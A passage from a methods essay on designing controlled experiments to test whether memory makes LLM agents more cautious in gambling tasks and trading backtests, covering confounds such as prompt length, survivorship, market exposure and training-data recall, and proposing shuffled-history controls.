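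A third test gave a clearer answer. With the irrelevant prose before every message, the model lost count in 15 of 20 shorter runs. The model never lost count when Serval also added a line giving the correct count, but it did in 19 runs when the added line was neutral text with the same number of tokens. The added length can't explain why the correct count helped, although that line also read more like an instruction than the neutral text did.

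A memory experiment can use the same control by giving the stateless agent irrelevant text of the same length, format and position as the history. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) did something similar with news in a backtest, where agents trade through a past period using historical prices. In some runs, the harness moved each stock's headlines to another stock, so the agents read the usual amount of news about the wrong companies. Compared with normal runs, the worst five-day loss was 0.8 percentage points larger with no headlines and 0.6 points larger with swapped ones (95 percent interval −0.4 to 1.4). These two estimates are too close for the data to separate the effect of losing the news from that of getting the wrong news, though Wang concludes that the content of the headlines did not matter.

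Wu and colleagues also controlled content, by planting twelve invented experiences in an agent's memory, of which three were useful, six neutral and three misleading. An agent that uses what it reads should do better with the useful ones and worse with the misleading ones. If all three kinds make it equally cautious, it is responding to having a memory, whatever its content. Liu and colleagues ran this type of test too when they replaced old rounds in the trust game, as described earlier.

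### Extra calls and instructions

Agents with memory often use more computation too. MindGym's summarising agent makes extra model calls to forecast outcomes and write summaries. Wu and colleagues' memory agent drafts eight portfolios for every decision.

Averaging several drafts can reduce risk even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose a model puts either nothing or everything into bitcoin, with equal probability. An agent that averages eight such drafts will put between 25 and 75 percent into bitcoin about 93 percent of the time, so it will rarely take an extreme position. Wu and colleagues therefore included an agent that averages three drafts made without memory. The closest control would make as many drafts as the memory agent does.

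Instructions can confound a comparison as much as computation can. Zhao and colleagues told their memory agents to consider in each round whether the current experience was worth storing as a rule. Writing a rule is a reflection step that the matched agents didn't have, and it might change a trade even if the harness then discarded the rule. Searching memory also adds steps. DeepSeek searched roughly four times per decision round, and each search prompted it to describe the market again.

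A placebo memory would control for this. Both agents would get the same tools and instructions, but the harness would answer one agent's searches with entries from an unrelated account. The entries would have to look plausible, because an agent that keeps getting useless results may stop searching.

One line in a prompt can have a large effect on risk. Wang added a rule asking GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent in cash when markets looked uncertain or were falling. The share of the account in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, memory reduced drawdown by at most 3.3 points, though over a much shorter period. Any advice that comes with a memory tool should therefore appear in the prompts for both configurations being compared.

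### What the stateless agent can see

The agent without memory may have another record of its past. Zhao and colleagues' matched agents could look up their recent decisions and results, and could also write files in a workspace and read them back. If those files lasted from one round to the next, they could have served as a notebook. This access gives both agents much of the same information, so the comparison understates the importance of memory.

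How much a stateless agent knows about its past also varies between tasks. In the Iowa gambling task, MindGym shows the balance. In a task with two reward options, it shows the total earned so far. In another, the player opens boxes to work out which of two colours is more common, and the board keeps showing every opened box, so the observation contains nearly all the history the agent needs. An average across tasks therefore mixes results from agents with almost no knowledge of their past and agents with most of the relevant history.

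In trading, the current portfolio gives the agent a partial history. Wang's prompts list each position's gain, the number of days the agent has held it, and the account's return since the start.

The remedy is to give both agents identical account state and then vary that state separately from the history. In the slot machine game, this takes four agents:

| | No log of past rounds | Log of the last six rounds |
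|---|---|---|
| Sees "balance 90" | Knows neither its losses nor its results | Knows recent results |
| Sees "balance 90, started with 100" | Knows it is behind | Knows both |

If the starting balance changes the agent's stake and adding the log has no further effect, the agent is responding to being behind, which doesn't require memory. The log has to be short because an agent could work out the starting balance from a full log.

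### Paths that diverge

Two agents in a matched pair soon stop facing the same decisions. If one loses 10 dollars in the first round and the other loses 20, they start the second round with different balances, and any later difference between their stakes may come from their balances rather than their memory configurations.

Cao and colleagues ran four tasks both as replays and as closed loops, with DeepSeek and Qwen, to measure how much this matters. In the replays, the neural network trained on human choices determined every action. The harness prompted the agent for an action, scored the answer, and then recorded the network's action in the agent's memory. The agents chose a different action from the network's 43 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the memory configuration. In Castle two-step, the choices available at the second door differed between replay and closed loop in 66.6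 percent of rounds.

The configuration with the highest human-likeness score changed in four of the eight combinations of task and model. All four changes were in the Iowa task and a weather prediction task, and some margins were tiny. In the replay of the weather task, for example, DeepSeek's retrieval score was only 0.001 higher than its window score. With five seeds, chance could explain some of these changes.

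DeepSeek's Iowa results show how a replay can miss an effect of memory. In the replay, its score was −0.738 without memory and averaged −0.744 with it. In the closed loop, memory raised the score from −0.501 to −0.268. The replay's history contained someone else's choices, and memory may have led DeepSeek to repeat past choices only when they were its own. But Qwen gained about as much from memory in the Iowa replay as in the closed loop, so this explanation doesn't hold for every model.

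A third method combines the advantages of both. The harness saves each decision from a closed-loop run and prompts the model to make it again, with and without its history, but carries out only the original choice. Wu and colleagues do much the same with their 16 drafts per date. The difference between the answers is the direct effect of memory on that decision, whereas the difference between complete runs also includes the effects of every earlier choice. For example, an agent with memory may hold more cash after a month because of its notes, or because earlier trades left it with a different portfolio.

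Runs can diverge even when nothing about memory changes. Wang compared 24 pairs of runs with the same model, period and seed, and their final returns differed by 5.4 percentage points on average. Runs with different seeds differed by 5.2 points. The seed determined the invented names of the stocks but not the model's answers, and the code had also changed slightly between some runs. A memory experiment therefore needs pairs of agents with the same configuration to measure how far apart two runs end up by chance.

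### Runs that end early

Agents that go bankrupt or quit drop out of the data, so averages for late rounds describe only the agents that are left. Suppose 50 agents always stake half of their balance and another 50 always stake a tenth. The average stake in round 1 is 30 percent. If 40 of the bold agents have gone bankrupt by round 20, the average among those still playing is about 17 percent. No agent has changed its strategy, but the drop could be mistaken for learned caution. Quitting can raise the average instead if the cautious agents leave first.

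Memory can also affect which runs finish. One MindGym task asks agents to rate their mood as they receive rewards, and a check ends the run if the ratings don't change enough in response to the rewards. This check ended 50 of 75 runs. DeepSeek finished one of its five runs without memory, four with summaries and none with retrieval. Comparing only the finished runs would therefore mean comparing groups whose membership depended partly on memory.

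In their main analysis, Cao and colleagues used only seeds that finished in all five configurations, which excluded 28 finished runs in the tasks with distinct choices. This keeps the comparison balanced but also removes starting conditions that caused at least one configuration to fail.

Serval handles early endings by calculating a hazard, the chance of a first error at a given step among runs that have not yet made one. The number of surviving runs alone can't show whether the risk is growing, because it falls even when the risk is constant. If agents have a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt in each round, only 36 percent will survive 20 rounds. In the ledger task, where the model also had to recognise repeated entries, it made 7 first errors in 3,713 steps before step 200 on one machine and 12 in 1,063 steps afterwards, so the hazard rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent. The hazard corrects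 for how many runs remain, but not for the possibility that the longest runs were easier from the start.

In a gambling experiment, researchers can report how many agents are still playing in each round and count those that have quit as staking zero. A bankrupt agent cannot choose a stake, so researchers should report the bankruptcy rate alongside the average stake. They could also give every agent a new balance at the start of each session but keep its memory, so that bankruptcy in one session would not remove the agent from the next.

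### Lower exposure and better judgement

An agent that invests less will lose less in a falling market, whether or not it understands the market. Wang separates the two by comparing each account's daily returns with those of the market and of three investment styles:

```
account return − Treasury bill return
    = α + β₁ market + β₂ size + β₃ growth + β₄ momentum + error
```

The betas measure exposure. An account split evenly between a broad stock fund and Treasury bills has a market beta of about 0.5, so when the market falls, it loses about half as much. Alpha (α) is the average return that exposure doesn't explain, the part that could reflect skill at choosing stocks.

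A fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 18.6 percent in 2022. The six models' average results ranged from a loss of 8.4 percent to a gain of 1.4 percent. The agents held an average of only 44 percent of their money in stocks, so these better results aren't necessarily evidence of good judgement. Across 91 runs in three periods, no run had an alpha significantly different from zero.

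*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese stocks. GPT-5.5 returned 61 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, compared with 37 percent for the market index. In a breakdown of its returns, general market gains added 40.0 points and investment styles added 11.8, while its choice of stocks within those styles subtracted 14.9. Stock selection helped only one of the ten models, by 0.2 points.

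Average stock exposure can hide poor timing. During the 2020 crash, Wang's agents had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14 percent at its low and 42 percent at the end of June, after much of the recovery. They carried less risk than the market but sold during the fall and bought back late. A memory full of recent losses could lead an agent to do the same, and its measured risk would still improve.

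Lower exposure is a result if the question is whether memory makes agents take less risk. It becomes a confound when researchers treat smaller losses as proof that memory improved the agent's decisions. One remedy is to scale the positions of the account without memory to match the exposure of the account with memory. Suppose the agent with memory has 20 percent of its account invested and the agent without memory has 60 percent. When the market falls by 10 percent, their accounts lose 2 and 6 percent. With its positions scaled to one third, the account without memory also loses 2 percent, so the agent with memory lost less only because it invested less.

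Wang also compares the agents' portfolios with random ones that keep each day's holding sizes but replace each stock with a random one from the same industry. On average, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile of these random portfolios, so their choice of stocks within each industry did no better than chance.

### Few runs in one market

How well a cautious trading agent performs depends partly on whether the market is rising or falling. Most of Wang's agents held a smaller share of growth companies than the market did, which saved them money in 2022 but earned them little in 2026. Zhao and colleagues' trading experiment covered only one month, with one pair of accounts per model, so we can't tell from it which results would hold in another month.

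All five of their models had smaller tail losses with memory, but this agreement could be due to chance. If memory had no effect and each model's loss were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would move in the same direction with probability 2/32, or 6.25 percent. Cao and colleagues note the same limit for their five seeds, where an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

An illustrative calculation shows how many pairs a comparison of returns might need. Suppose each account has a daily volatility of 2 percent, runs for 30 days and has a correlation of 0.8 with its match. Treating the days as independent:

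```
SD of one 30-day return       2 × √30 = 10.95 points
SD of the pair's difference   10.95 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 6.93 points
pairs needed                  ((1.96 + 0.84) × 6.93 / 3)² ≈ 42
```

SD is the standard deviation. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 377 pairs. If daily volatility were 1 percent, about 11 pairs would be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

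The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs run in the same month are not. If memory makes agents hold more cash, a market fall will favour the memory account in every pair at once. Suppose the differences in any two pairs have a correlation of 0.2. The 42 pairs would then be worth only about 4.6 independent ones:

```
42 / (1 + 41 × 0.2) = 4.6
```

Adding more pairs in the same month would help very little. At this correlation, even an unlimited number would give no more information than five independent pairs, so the experiment needs more months.

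Detecting a change in decisions takes fewer runs than detecting a change in returns. Wang's cash rule lowered the share invested in stocks in all six pairs, a clear effect in a sample far too small to detect a 3-point change in return. The share invested is also a more direct measure of whether memory changes risk-taking.

### Prices the model remembers

Backtests allow many runs in many kinds of market, but the model may have learned during training what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any price data. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero.

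*From Knowing to Doing* tests the effect of this recall by showing real stock codes and dates, or hiding either or both, while leaving the numbers unchanged. In one test, the agent saw its account and a list of stocks but no prices. Step-3.5-Flash traded and lost a little money when the codes were real, but kept everything in cash when they were invented. In runs with prices and real codes, its stated reasons included events that were not in the data, such as a jump in a chipmaker's share price on a particular day.

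Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the masked data was anonymous by asking ten models to identify the stock and date from it. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2 percent of the time, and no model identified both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5 percent of the time.

A trading agent can profit by recalling events from its training data. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash traded around company earnings announcements from before its training cutoff. It gained an average of 0.326 percent per announcement when it saw the company's name and the date, and 0.014 percent when it didn't. In Wang's backtest, real names mainly led agents to hold more stock. Market beta was higher with names in 38 of 43 pairs, by an average of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with names than without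 them.

Recall of prices from training does not cancel out between the two agents in a matched pair, even though they have the same weights, if the stored history helps the model recognise what it is trading. Months of dated trades in named companies are easy to identify, even when a single day's prices may not be. The memory agent could then do better by recalling prices, even if its own experience contributed nothing. Recall can also hide a benefit of memory, since a model that already knows how a year went has less to learn from notes about it.

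Persistent memory makes it harder to mask companies' identities with invented codes. Zhu and colleagues keep the codes the same within a run but shuffle them between runs. If an agent carried its notes into the next run, it would associate a lesson about one company with another. The codes therefore have to stay the same for as long as the memory lasts, and the harness has to mask the notes as well as the current prompt.

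A backtest can also leak future information into memory by storing a result too early. If an agent buys a stock and the harness immediately records its return over the next 20 days, the agent's next decision will draw on prices that don't exist yet. Wu and colleagues avoid this in one of their benchmarks by releasing each result only after its 20 trading days have passed. Small timing errors can create large false gains. In Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade when the test matched news to prices by calendar date, but it lost 0.067 percent when each headline became available only after publication and the trade was made at the next market opening.

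Using only prices from after the training cutoff avoids recall but leaves less data. Only one of the ten short periods in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark fell entirely after the cutoff of their main test model. Games with random outcomes have no past prices to recall, so they are better suited to testing memory itself. Well-known games still need their labels shuffled, because a model could recall, for example, which decks are good from published descriptions of the Iowa task.

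### A design that separates the causes

With these controls combined, every agent in round 20 of the earlier slot machine game has 90 dollars and faces machine B. The agents all get the same instructions, tools and account state, and differ only in the text that appears where the six-round history would go.

| Text in the prompt | What it keeps from the real history | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
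| Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Irrelevant text | Length, format and position | All information about the game |
| Shuffled history | Also each machine's record, the stakes and the final balance | The losing streak |
| Real history | Everything | Nothing |

A random shuffle could produce impossible balances or put the machines out of turn. Exchanging the stakes and results of rounds 14 and 17, both on machine B, and of rounds 15 and 18, both on machine C, avoids both problems. The results then alternate between losses and wins, and the balance after each round is 73, 100, 73, 93, 81 and 90. Every machine still has one win and one loss, and the last round is still a 9-dollar win. If the machines' odds never change, the two histories contain the same evidence about them. An agent that stakes more after the real history than after the shuffled one is therefore responding to the order of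 the results, most likely to the three losses in a row.

A similar control can test whether the agent uses the evidence about machine B. In a longer game where the machines come up in random order, the harness can swap B's label with that of a machine that has won more often. The streaks and balances stay the same, but B now looks like a better bet, so an agent that learns from results should raise its stake on B.

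The researchers would first run many closed-loop games with different seeds, both with the real history and without any. They would include pairs of games with the same memory configuration to measure how much results differ by chance. They would then save a sample of decisions from these games and present each one again with all four texts. With 200 saved decisions and ten answers per text, this requires 8,000 model calls, which take far less time than months of live trading. Replaying the same recorded games to several models would show whether they respond differently to the same history.

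The main measure should be the share of the balance staked, reported alongside the dollar amount. The results should also include the number of agents still playing in each round. A trading version would report the share invested at every decision and the account's market exposure, and would cover several separate periods.

The saved decisions and the complete games may give different results. If the real history raises the average stake by 5 percentage points in the saved decisions and the irrelevant text has no effect, the information in the history must be changing individual bets. If the saved decisions show no difference, but the complete games differ by more than games with the same configuration do, the saved sample may have missed the decisions that the history affected. Repeating the test on the first few rounds, before the balances have moved far apart, would show whether a small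 early effect grew during the games.
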